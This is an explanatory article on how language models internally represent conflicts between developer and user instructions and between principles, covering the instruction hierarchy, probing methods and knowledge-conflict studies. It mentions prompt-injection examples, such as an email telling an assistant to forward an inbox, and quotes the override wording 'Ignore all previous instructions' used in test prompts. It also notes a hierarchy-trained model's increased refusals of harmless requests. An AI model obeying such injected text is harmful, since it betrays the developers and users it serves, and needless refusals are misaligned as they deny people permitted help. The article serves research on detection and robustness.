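# How language models represent conflicting instructions and conflicting principles

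## What counts as a conflict, and what it means for a model to represent one

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Assistants built on these models receive text in labelled messages. The application's developer writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets rules for the model. The user writes requests, and programs the model can call, such as a search engine, return output. The instructions in these messages sometimes conflict, so that no single response can satisfy all of them. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations behind a model's answers, have begun to examine whether models represent these conflicts internally and whether those representations affect which instructions the model follows.

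Suppose a developer's system prompt requires every response to be valid JSON, a rigid data format that other software can read, and a user asks for a plain-English explanation of machine learning with no JSON. The model should return JSON, because the developer set the rule and the developer's software will probably fail on anything else. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible demands like this one, such as English against Spanish or bullet points against paragraphs. They put one demand in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, and used a program to check every response. Given only one of the two demands, each of the eight models complied at least 94% of the time. Given both, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases, with the lowest rate from Llama-3.1-8B, a small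 model from Meta. All eight models are openly downloadable and none is among the strongest commercial systems, so the range may be different for those systems.

### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy settles the JSON case in the developer's favour. It is the intended ranking of instruction sources, with system above user and user above tool output. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), along with a way to train models to follow it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits them with the first training-based response to the problem. They attributed the problem to models giving a developer's text and a stranger's text the same priority, much as if a computer ran every program with the full privileges of the operating system. For example,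 an assistant reading a user's email could obey a line telling it to forward the whole inbox to the sender.

Wallace and colleagues called a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it fits with the instructions above it and misaligned if it does not. For a car-salesman bot, a user's instruction to speak Spanish is aligned, while an instruction to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned. A request to explain the Navier–Stokes equation is also misaligned by their definition, even though nothing in the system prompt forbids it.

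For aligned instructions, the team broke a compound request (such as a twenty-line poem in Spanish) into pieces, placed them at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that had the same general training without them. Robustness was up to 63% higher on the main set of attacks, and up to 34% higher on kinds of attack that the team had deliberately kept out of training. However, the new model refused more often on two tests made up of harmless requests that look like attacks.

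They took the results as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. That is a fair claim about its behaviour but a weaker one about its internal processing, because a model can learn to answer as though an instruction were absent without ever comparing it with the one above it. Ignoring all low-ranked text would fail on the aligned examples, so the model must have learned some way to tell aligned instructions from conflicting ones. But it could have done so partly by recognising features typical of attacks, which would fit its extra refusals of harmless prompts that resemble them.

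OpenAI has since written the ranking into its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts the rule in one line: "Instructions with higher authority override those with lower authority." The levels run as follows:

1. Root: fixed rules that come only from the Spec and that nobody can override.
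2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary through its own messages.
3. Developer: instructions from the people who build applications on the model.
4. User: instructions from the people who use those applications.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.
6. No authority: tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

"System" in this list means OpenAI, and the text that research papers call the system prompt is usually a developer message in OpenAI's terms. When instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence, but when two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

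OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented it as a reorganisation around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". As Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) paraphrases it, OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within the bounds set by both.

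CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that Anthropic also guides its Claude models with a written "constitution" of principles. Mowshowitz sharply contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. That emphasis presumably leaves Claude to settle more conflicts by its own judgement.

Researchers commonly measure how well models obey the ranking with IHEval (Zhang et al., 2025), a benchmark that scores them separately on prompts whose instructions agree and prompts whose instructions conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran et al., 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 88.5% where the instructions agreed and 34.8% where they conflicted when it could reason in writing before answering. A short reminder that the system prompt takes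 precedence raised the score on conflicting prompts to 46.5%. On the larger and newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same reminder raised that score from 71.1% to 91.0%, so that model could apply the ranking in many cases where it had not done so without the reminder. These scores don't show whether a model missed the conflict or noticed it and chose wrongly.

### How strict a definition of conflict

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, wrote the hierarchy down as a formula. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of instructions in the context, and let each instruction $i$ inherit a privilege level $\ell_i$ from the message that contains it. The instructions that the model should obey, the active set, are

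$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{I} \setminus \{\, i \in \mathcal{I} : \text{some } j \in \mathcal{I} \text{ has } \ell_j \succ \ell_i \text{ and conflicts with } i \,\}.$$

In the running example, $\mathcal{I}$ contains the demand for JSON and the demand for prose, the first outranks the second, and $\mathcal{A}$ keeps only the demand for JSON. The formula does not cover two instructions of equal rank. For those, OpenAI's rule is that the later one takes precedence.

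Kariyappa and Suh count two instructions as conflicting if one violates the constraints the other imposes, including the unwritten constraint that the model stay within what the higher-ranked party authorised. By that definition, the Navier–Stokes question conflicts with the car-salesman prompt. A stricter definition counts only pairs that no single response can satisfy. Under it, the question doesn't conflict with the prompt, since the bot could explain the equation and go on selling cars. The JSON example meets the stricter definition only because the user ruled JSON out. If the user had merely asked for plain English, the model could have returned a JSON object containing a plain English sentence. Most experiments on internal signals use strict conflicts because they are easier to build and score. A detector that works on them may not work on conflicts that meet only the looser definition.

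Whether a message creates a conflict also depends on context. Kariyappa and Suh describe an email that asks when a company's next model will come out, sent to an assistant whose developer has forbidden it to share project details. If the user asks the assistant to summarize new emails, the message is plain data. If the user asks it to reply to new emails, the same message becomes an instruction that conflicts with the developer's rule. A model therefore has to relate several messages to one another to register a conflict.

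### When nobody outranks anybody

Now suppose a user shows the model a poor wedding speech that he will give in an hour, and asks what it thinks. Only one person is making a request, so there is no second party for the hierarchy to rank. Honesty favours telling him the speech is poor, but kindness favours a gentler response when he has only an hour left. This is a principle conflict, a request on which two of the model's own norms favour different responses.

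OpenAI resolves some of these conflicts by turning principles into ranked instructions, since each policy in the Model Spec has a level of authority just as a message does. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. A user who wants help making a bomb should be refused because the request crosses a hard safety boundary. A user who wants the model to roast him should generally get his way, because the policy against abuse has lower authority than his request. This method works wherever OpenAI foresaw the conflict and ranked the two sides. Elsewhere the model has to weigh the principles against each other. The 2026 edition has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first of them the foundation, but Mowshowitz observes that they often conflict. Defaulting to inaction would not help with the speech,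 since the man would read a refusal to comment as a verdict.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in information from the tokens before it, does some further calculation, and adds the result to the token's vector. The vectors that the model computes at each layer are its activations, and the running sum that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each vector in its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

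At the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to respond, its computation must have access to whatever it will use from the system prompt and the user's message. Researchers therefore often look for representations of conflict at this token.

Because a model's activations derive from the prompt, some trace of a conflict in the prompt is bound to survive in them, whether or not the model represents the conflict. Given all the activations, a powerful enough program might reconstruct the text and work out that JSON and prose are incompatible, even if the model never did. For this reason researchers mostly rely on a very simple readout, the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and compares it with a threshold. If a linear probe can recover a property on prompts it wasn't trained on, the model has probably computed that property itself.

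### Presence, source and outcome

A probe on the JSON example could pick up any of three signals. A presence signal separates prompts that contain a conflict from matched prompts that do not. A source signal indicates which role a piece of text comes from. An outcome signal indicates which side the response will follow. Studies often conflate these signals, but a model can have any one without the other two.

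Presence is the easiest to mistake for something else. There are four ways to fill the two slots:

| System prompt asks for | User asks for | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | JSON | no |
| JSON | prose | yes |
| prose | JSON | yes |
| prose | prose | no |

Let $s$ be $+1$ when the system prompt asks for JSON and $-1$ when it asks for prose, and let $u$ do the same for the user's message. The two conflict exactly when the product $su$ is $-1$. Suppose a model stores both requests side by side and does nothing more with them, so that its activation vector is $h = h_0 + s\,a + u\,b$ for some fixed directions $a$ and $b$. A linear probe with weights $w$ then computes $w \cdot h_0 + s\,(w \cdot a) + u\,(w \cdot b)$. The terms in $s$ and $u$ cancel when this output is averaged over the two prompts without a conflict, and they also cancel over the two prompts with one, so both averages equal $w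 \cdot h_0$. No threshold can therefore separate the conflicting prompts from the other two, and the probe can classify at most three of the four correctly.

Such a model encodes both instructions perfectly but has no presence signal. For the probe to succeed, the activations need a further component that varies with the product $su$, which means that some layer has compared the two requests. Good evidence would therefore be a probe that gets all four prompts right and also works on a pair of demands it never trained on, such as English against Spanish. Without the second condition, the probe may have found only that the model represents JSON and prose as incompatible. If an experiment compares only the first two rows of the table, the probe can succeed just by detecting that the user asked for prose.

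A source signal doesn't require a conflict, because even a single instruction has a source, and the model may well keep track of it. To test for a source signal, a researcher can place the same sentence, "respond in valid JSON", once in the system prompt and once in the user's message, and see whether the activations on those identical words differ consistently. The researcher then has to rule out that a probe is picking up only position, since system prompts come first.

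Instructions can also conflict when they come from the same source, as when a user asks for JSON and prose in the same message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used such prompts as a control. One of the models they tested, Google's Gemma-3-27B, comes close to this situation even when one instruction is in the system prompt, because its message format has no separate system role and pastes the system prompt into the user's turn. The model still remarked on the contradiction in 34% of its responses to conflicting instructions, so in those cases it had registered the conflict by the time it wrote the remark, if not earlier. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call its eventual choice roughly a coin-flip, but they measured something narrower: an instruction in the system slot did only two percentage points better than it did in a control with both instructions in the user's message.

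A signal that predicts the outcome of a conflict may not represent the conflict at all. Suppose a model simply follows the most recent request about format. If the system prompt asks for JSON and the user then asks for prose, the model will write prose, and its activations at the last token of the prompt will indicate prose exactly as they would if the system prompt were empty. A probe could predict which instruction wins every time, even though the model never represented a conflict. Swapping the demands helps. If the system prompt always asks for JSON, "the system side will win" and "the response will be JSON" are true in the same cases, and only prompts with the requests reversed can distinguish them.

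Even then, a probe has to predict the outcome better than the prompt's surface features do. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier on which pair of demands was in play, which way round they were, and the style of each one's wording, without any activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted which demand won with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 (accuracy averaged over the two outcomes, so that guessing scores 0.5). An outcome probe that reaches 0.80 on that model is therefore not yet evidence that the activations carry anything beyond these features.

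Finding any of these signals does not show whether the model uses it. To learn that, researchers have to alter the activations while the model is writing and see whether the response changes.

The wedding speech has no source signal, since only one person has asked for anything. Presence (that honesty and kindness conflict here) and outcome (which of them the response will favor) still apply, but both are harder to test. Balp-Straffon and colleagues kept to format, wording and style because a program can check those, and they leave open whether their findings extend to conflicts of meaning or safety. A program can't as easily check whether "your guests will love it" was honest, so a person or another model has to label it, and the quality of those labels limits what any probe trained on them can show.

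## How researchers read a conflict out of a model's activations

To find out whether a model has a presence, source or outcome signal, researchers run a probing study. They write prompts, label them, record the model's activations at some layer and token, fit a linear probe to part of the data, and test it on the rest. The labels determine which signal the probe can find. A careless choice elsewhere in the study can produce a high score even when the model lacks the signal.

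### Prompts and labels

Balp-Straffon and colleagues built 102,500 conflict prompts per model by combining the 41 pairs of demands, two ways to assign each pair to the system and user messages, 50 tasks (such as explaining photosynthesis), and five wordings for each message. One system wording calls the configuration locked, and one user wording opens with "Ignore all previous instructions". Another 12,300 prompts contain either a single demand or both demands in the user's message.

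A researcher could label such a collection in two ways. One is to mark each prompt as conflict or no conflict and train a probe to detect whether a conflict is present. The other is to keep only the conflict prompts, mark which message each response followed, and train a probe to predict that outcome. Balp-Straffon's team did the second, and dropped responses that followed both demands or neither. Programs called checkers assign the labels, so a flawed checker produces wrong labels. After an audit, the team revised 19 of the 41 checkers, but the one for tense still mainly counts past-tense verbs, so a response in the future tense passes as present.

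A probe that detects prompt injections almost perfectly can be much worse at predicting whether the model will obey them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that the model has to process, such as an email. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes a detector called BASIS, for which Qin and colleagues trained separate probes for the presence of an injection and for obedience to it. The presence probes separated injected prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000 on six models. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the presence probes' scores were used to pick out the injections that the model would obey, the AUROC was only 0.707. Probes trained on obedience reached 0.953.

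Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors on two models. The two detectors aimed at the presence or recognition of an attack distinguished harmless prompts from failed attacks better than from successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that being blatant makes an attack easy both to recognise and to refuse.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Researchers prefer to probe the last token of the prompt partly because a probe at later tokens may just be reading the response. Once a model has written an opening brace, for example, the response will probably be JSON. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fixed the probe at the last prompt token for Llama-3.1-8B, but their best probes for two other models read the last generated token (Qwen2.5-7B) and the first generated token (gpt-oss-20b). Those two probes therefore didn't predict the outcome before the response began.

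In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to choose which token to probe. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and a true one about Toronto. Then they copied activations from the true run into the false run, one layer and one position at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model towards answering "TRUE". Swaps mattered at the city's name, at the end of the prompt, and around the full stop that closed the statement. They probed at the full stop, where the model seemed to store information about the whole statement. When they probed at the last word instead, the largest differences in activations sometimes reflected only which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" formed their own cluster, whether true or false.

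A probe can also combine activations from several tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, with probes that first merge the activations of a whole text into one vector.

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best one, which inflates the accuracy. Suppose a 32-layer model has no signal and the test set holds 100 prompts. Accuracy at each layer would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the best of 32 independent scores would average about 0.60. Real layers share much of their content, so the inflation would be smaller but still present. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring the probe on another avoids this inflation.

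### Three ways to fit a linear probe

Let $h$ be the activation vector that a prompt produces at the chosen layer and token, and let the label $y$ be 1 if the response followed the system prompt and 0 if it followed the user. The average activations of the two classes are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each number in the vector varies and how closely each pair varies together. The probe compares a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ with a threshold, and the three standard methods differ in how they choose the weights $w$.

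The simplest is the difference in means, which points from the average of one class to the average of the other:

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

The mass-mean direction corrects this for noise that the numbers share:

$$w_{\text{MM}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Marks and Tegmark call both formulas "mass-mean" and note that the second amounts to linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. For both, the natural threshold is halfway between the two projected averages.

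Logistic regression has no such formula. It searches for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i + b)}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the probe assigns to $y_i = 1$. The sum grows quickly when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label, and the last term is a penalty that keeps the weights small.

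An invented example shows why the methods disagree. Suppose a model's activations hold only two numbers, which average $(1, 0)$ when the model follows the system prompt and $(-1, 0)$ when it follows the user. Within each class, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

The difference in means is $(2, 0)$, so this probe uses only the first number. That number averages 1 in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The probe misclassifies a case when noise moves the number more than one standard deviation toward the threshold, so it classifies about 84% of cases correctly.

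For the mass-mean direction,

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

so the probe scores each case by the first number minus 0.9 times the second. The second number averages zero in both classes and is useless alone. But most of its noise is also in the first number, so subtracting it cancels that noise. The averages stay at 1 and $-1$ while the variance drops to $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$. The standard deviation is now 0.44, the threshold lies 2.3 standard deviations away, and the probe classifies about 99% correctly. The cosine between the two directions is $1/\sqrt{1.81}$, or about 0.74, which is an angle of 42 degrees.

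Marks and Tegmark prove that, given unlimited data from two normally distributed classes with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the mass-mean direction.

So the weights of a good classifier need not point in the direction along which the model represents a feature. In the invented model, the outcome varies only along the first axis, and the better probe leans well away from it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured this gap in real models. They took activations from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and trained logistic-regression probes to predict which of them would produce the right answer if copied into a run where the model answers at once. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the difference in means between the two classes was 0.30 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23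 on Qwen2.5-7B. The weights also shifted more than the difference in means did when the training questions changed. This matters most to researchers who want to change the response by adding a direction to the activations, because the best classifier's weights may be a poor choice of direction.

The correction for noise also has a drawback, because it relies on the noise behaving the same way in new prompts. If the correlation in the invented model became $-0.9$ for some new type of conflict, the mass-mean probe would fall to about 71% while the difference in means stayed at 84%. Marks and Tegmark applied the correction only when they tested a probe on the dataset its training examples came from. $\Sigma$ is also hard to estimate, because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Balp-Straffon and colleagues add a tiny constant to its diagonal to keep the inverse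 stable.

All three methods can miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that this should be uncommon, because a transformer passes information between its parts largely through linear maps, and anything it reads through such a map has to lie in the same directions in every context. But when they trained a small network with a nonlinear output layer on a division task, the network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. A probe that scores at chance is therefore weak evidence that a signal is absent.

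### Scoring on held-out prompts

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can separate almost any labelling of a few thousand prompts, so only its score on new prompts counts. Those prompts must not be too similar to the training prompts. The 25 combinations of wording around one task and one pair of demands are near-copies of one another, and a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas had a similar problem, because activations from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. They divided the questions into five groups, with everything from one question in the same group, and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. They chose the size of the penalty using only those four groups.

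Plain accuracy is misleading when one side usually wins. If a model follows the user in nine conflicts out of ten, a classifier that always predicts "user" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the average of 100% on user wins and 0% on system wins. AUROC also ignores how common each outcome is, but it measures only how well the probe ranks the cases, without using a threshold. A probe that ranks the cases perfectly but has a badly placed threshold can have an AUROC of 1.0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so scores on the two measures aren't directly comparable.

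### What else a probe could be reading

Suppose a study has equal numbers of format and language conflicts, and the system prompt wins 90% of the format conflicts and 10% of the language conflicts. Someone who knows only the type of conflict can predict "system" for format and "user" for language and be right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy is also 0.90, because the two outcomes are equally common overall. A model surely represents whether its prompt is about format or language, so a probe on its activations can reach 0.90 even if they hold no other information about how a particular conflict will end.

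A metadata baseline, a classifier that sees only surface facts about the prompts, can show whether a probe may be detecting only the type of conflict. In the two-type study the baseline also scores 0.90, so the probe does no better than surface facts alone. Testing within one type also reveals the problem, because a probe that predicts "system" for every format conflict has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on those conflicts, which is chance level.

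A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe that predicts how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a classifier built on word frequencies by 0.11, but its lead over a classifier fitted to the model's own uncertainty was 0.033 (95% interval $-0.074$ to $0.141$), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper recommends comparing probes with fitted baselines of this kind by default.

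Permuting the labels tests whether information has leaked from the training set to the test set. The researcher shuffles the labels at random and retrains the probe, and the score on held-out prompts should drop to 0.5 if nothing has leaked. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a related control to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probes on those. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity. The linear probe's gap is much larger, so its accuracy is much better evidence about ELMo.

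*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". That would be a mistake for the two-type study, because shuffling all the labels destroys the link between conflict type and outcome. The probe's accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.5, so it appears to pass. A better control shuffles the labels only within each type, so the system still wins 90% of format conflicts. The probe still scores 0.90 on these shuffled labels, which shows that it relies on conflict type.

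Mehrafarin and Konstas used this stricter shuffle. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning rescued the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. They therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC was 0.55 with shuffled labels and 0.84 with the real ones.

A stricter test is transfer to a type of conflict absent from the probe's training data, such as formal against casual tone. A probe that had learned only "format means system" would have no basis for classifying these cases. Failure is hard to interpret, though, because the model might represent the outcome of each type along a different direction. A score well below 0.5 is more informative, since it means the probe relies on a feature whose correlation with the label reverses between the two types. Marks and Tegmark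 found an extreme case in LLaMA-2-13B, where true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along its opposite. Training on both kinds together improved transfer to other statements. In a conflict study, swapping which message makes which demand serves the same purpose.

Researchers also test whether a probe trained at one token position works at another. A failure shows only that the two positions don't share a direction. Activations at the end of the system prompt can't depend on the user's message, because it comes later, so a probe there can predict the winner only from the system prompt. Its accuracy is the baseline that a probe at the end of the whole prompt has to beat.

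Probes that detect whether a conflict is present need matched prompts without one. A prompt with two demands is longer than a prompt with one, so a probe could tell them apart by length alone. Gupta and Tembey put their attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts into the same layout, a trusted task followed by external content, but they acknowledge that wording, length and source may still account for some of their results. They also cite a case study by Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) in which length, position or visual appearance could explain a near-perfect score at detecting injections.

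In the four-way design of JSON and prose, the two prompts without a conflict each make the same demand twice, so a probe could separate them from the others by detecting repetition rather than conflict. A careful study would therefore add prompts whose two demands differ but are compatible, such as a request for JSON in the system prompt and for Spanish in the user's message.

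## Whether models register that two inputs disagree

Researchers have looked for signals that a conflict is present mostly in knowledge conflicts, where two passages in the context disagree about a fact, or a passage disagrees with what the model learned in training. These conflicts are easier to match with controls than conflicts between instructions, because a researcher can attach a supporting passage to one copy of a question and a contradicting passage to another, and keep everything else the same.

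### A passage against the model's memory

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, tested whether a probe could detect when a passage contradicts an answer Llama3-8B has memorised. They first asked each question with no passage to find the memorised answer. Then they built two groups of prompts, one with passages supporting that answer and one with passages contradicting it. At each layer they trained a logistic-regression probe on the last token of the prompt to tell the groups apart. The best probe was right about 90% of the time.

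Both groups pair one question with one passage, so the probe could not succeed by counting passages. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The first is that a model could register that a name doesn't fit its passage without recalling the answer to the question. The contradicting passages in NQSwap, the main dataset, are ordinary passages in which the compilers replaced the answer with another name and left the rest of the text alone, so a passage about a physicist's childhood might now name a footballer.

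The probe may also have been detecting false statements in general. If the model's memorised answers are mostly correct, the passages that contradict them are mostly false, and Marks and Tegmark had already found that true and false statements separate in LLaMA-2's activations. The two explanations overlap, since a model can only detect a falsehood by comparing it with something it learned. Testing the probe on questions where the model's memorised answer is wrong would help distinguish them, because there a true passage creates the conflict.

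Llama2-7B showed the same trend, and the group's longer paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), reports similar probes. Both papers study conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, so neither can show whether the same direction would also mark a conflict between two passages.

### Passages that contradict each other

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, assembled 5,781 examples of six types of conflict between passages. They paired each example with another that has the same question but passages that are consistent with each other.

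| Type | What disagrees | What the consistent twin keeps | Where a probe separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | claims that hold at different dates | passages that fit one date | earliest layers of the six, with ambiguity |
| Ambiguity | passages about different people with the same name | passages about one of them | earliest layers of the six, with temporal |
| Misinformation | true and false evidence | the true evidence | later layers |
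| Inferential | lines of reasoning with different conclusions | the original line of reasoning | later layers |
| Granularity | a general answer and a more specific one | passages at one level of detail | early and late layers, less well between |
| Perspective | opposing stances on a question | passages that share a stance | best in the middle layers |

For each type of conflict and each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on 787 to 1,020 such pairs. They call the result a concept activation vector, which is the direction a linear classifier learns for separating examples with a concept from examples without it. Most types reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle-to-late layers, and the types ranked in a similar order in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that models have a strong latent awareness of conflict.

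That conclusion is weakened by how the consistent twins were built, which was usually by removing passages. One temporal example asks which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. One passage places him at Cleveland State in the early 2000s, and another places him at Macquarie for the 14 years up to 2038. Keeping only the passage that fits one date leaves a single passage. Temporal examples have 2.26 passages on average, so for most of them a probe could identify the conflicting version by detecting that there is more than one passage. Ambiguity examples average 2.94 passages, and their twins omit every passage about the other namesakes.

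These are also the two types that the probes separate earliest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to both types' reliance on explicit markers, which early layers can process. But they also classify 93.5% of the temporal conflicts as implicit, meaning that they need at least two steps of inference across passages. If early layers can separate such examples, the probe is probably detecting something simpler than the contradiction, such as the number of passages or dates.

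The misinformation and inferential types have a different problem, which is that the probe may detect GPT-5's writing style instead of conflict. In some of their source datasets, GPT-5 wrote the conflicting evidence, so its text appears only in the conflicting version. The prompt for the misinformation examples included an instruction to match the style of the original, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

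Still, passage counts and style can't fully explain the results, because some of the probes failed. Yang and colleagues compared two sources of perspective conflicts. In Perspectrum, one passage affirms a claim and another denies it, and the probe's AUROC was high and stable across layers. In AllSides, news outlets of different political leanings cover the same event but select and frame the facts differently. There the AUROC was near chance, even though the consistent versions were also made by removing articles. Perspective examples have 4.48 passages on average, so the two versions overlap in length and a count is less informative. A similar gap appeared between two sources of inferential conflicts. The probe did well across layers on EntailmentBank, where two chains of reasoning end in openly incompatible conclusions. On FOLIO, where the incompatibility appears only after combining several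 premises, it did worse in the early layers and declined in the last ones.

The best-supported reading of this study is that Llama-3.1-8B's activations seem to register disagreements that are visible when two sentences are compared directly, and register much less of the disagreements that have to be inferred. Two of the six types don't involve a contradiction, because a broad diagnosis and a more specific one can both be right, and two people can share a name.

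### Whether one detector works for every kind of conflict

Yang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of conflict, so high scores on six types don't imply one shared signal. Their other measurements suggest that the types differ. They compared conflicting prompts with their twins by the share of variation among activations that lies along the ten strongest directions. Temporal conflicts concentrated the variation into fewer directions, ambiguity and granularity conflicts spread it out, and misinformation and inferential conflicts left it nearly unchanged. Removing passages could also produce some of these differences. Training a probe on five types and scoring it on the sixth would test directly for a shared signal.

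*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) did test transfer, but with a signal of whether the response followed the prompt or memory. The researchers had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve Python problems. They then repeated each problem with a statement that a function or operator the model had used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should no longer use it. They counted the new response as following the prompt if it avoided that function or operator, and as following memory if it still used it. They did the same with questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, using a false statement in the prompt.

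Bae and colleagues trained a probe that predicts, with up to 80.65% accuracy, whether a response follows the prompt or the model's memory when the two disagree. They describe this as detecting knowledge conflicts, but the probe can't show whether the model registers the disagreement, because its training data include no prompts without one. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) has the same limitation. It found that middle-layer activations indicate which source a model used.

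Bae and colleagues trained the probe on the factual questions and tested it on the code. Accuracy stayed close to 50% at most layers and peaked at 80.65% in the 8B model, somewhere in layers 18 to 21. They take this as evidence that the distinction carries over between domains, most clearly in larger models. The peak is well above what chance would produce, but a researcher who didn't already know which layers to use would have got much lower accuracy. If a signal for which side wins barely transfers from geography questions to Python, it would be unwise to assume that a signal for the presence of a conflict transfers across a larger gap.

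### Images, text and memory

The highest scores come from models that take images as well as text. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, built inputs that each contain exactly one conflict, either between the image and the text or between one of them and what the model learned in training. They collected about 7,500 responses from three open models that reason at length before answering.

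Tang and colleagues distinguish an objective conflict, which is present in the input, from an effective conflict, which is active at a given step of the model's reasoning. They had another language model mark the stretches of each response where an effective conflict appeared. These stretches occurred in 78% to 90% of the responses, depending on the model, but covered only about 4% to 7% of the tokens. They then trained a linear probe to classify each token of the reasoning as one of three types of conflict or as no conflict.

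The probe's reported AUROCs range from 93.2% to 98.8% when each marked stretch of text is scored by its highest-scoring token, and from 81.7% to 96.9% when every token is judged separately. The highest figures in both ranges come from recognising particular types of conflict. Detecting whether there is any conflict depends on how well the probe separates "no conflict" from the other classes. On single tokens, its AUROC for "no conflict" was 81.7%, 83.0% and 88.7% in the three models, the lowest of the four classes in each.

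The probe missed 46.6% of the tokens in marked stretches and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens belonged to a conflict, then in 1,000 tokens the probe would flag about 27 of the 50 conflict tokens and 107 of the other 950, so about four out of five flagged tokens would be false alarms. Scoring whole stretches hides most of these errors, but someone must first mark where each stretch begins and ends.

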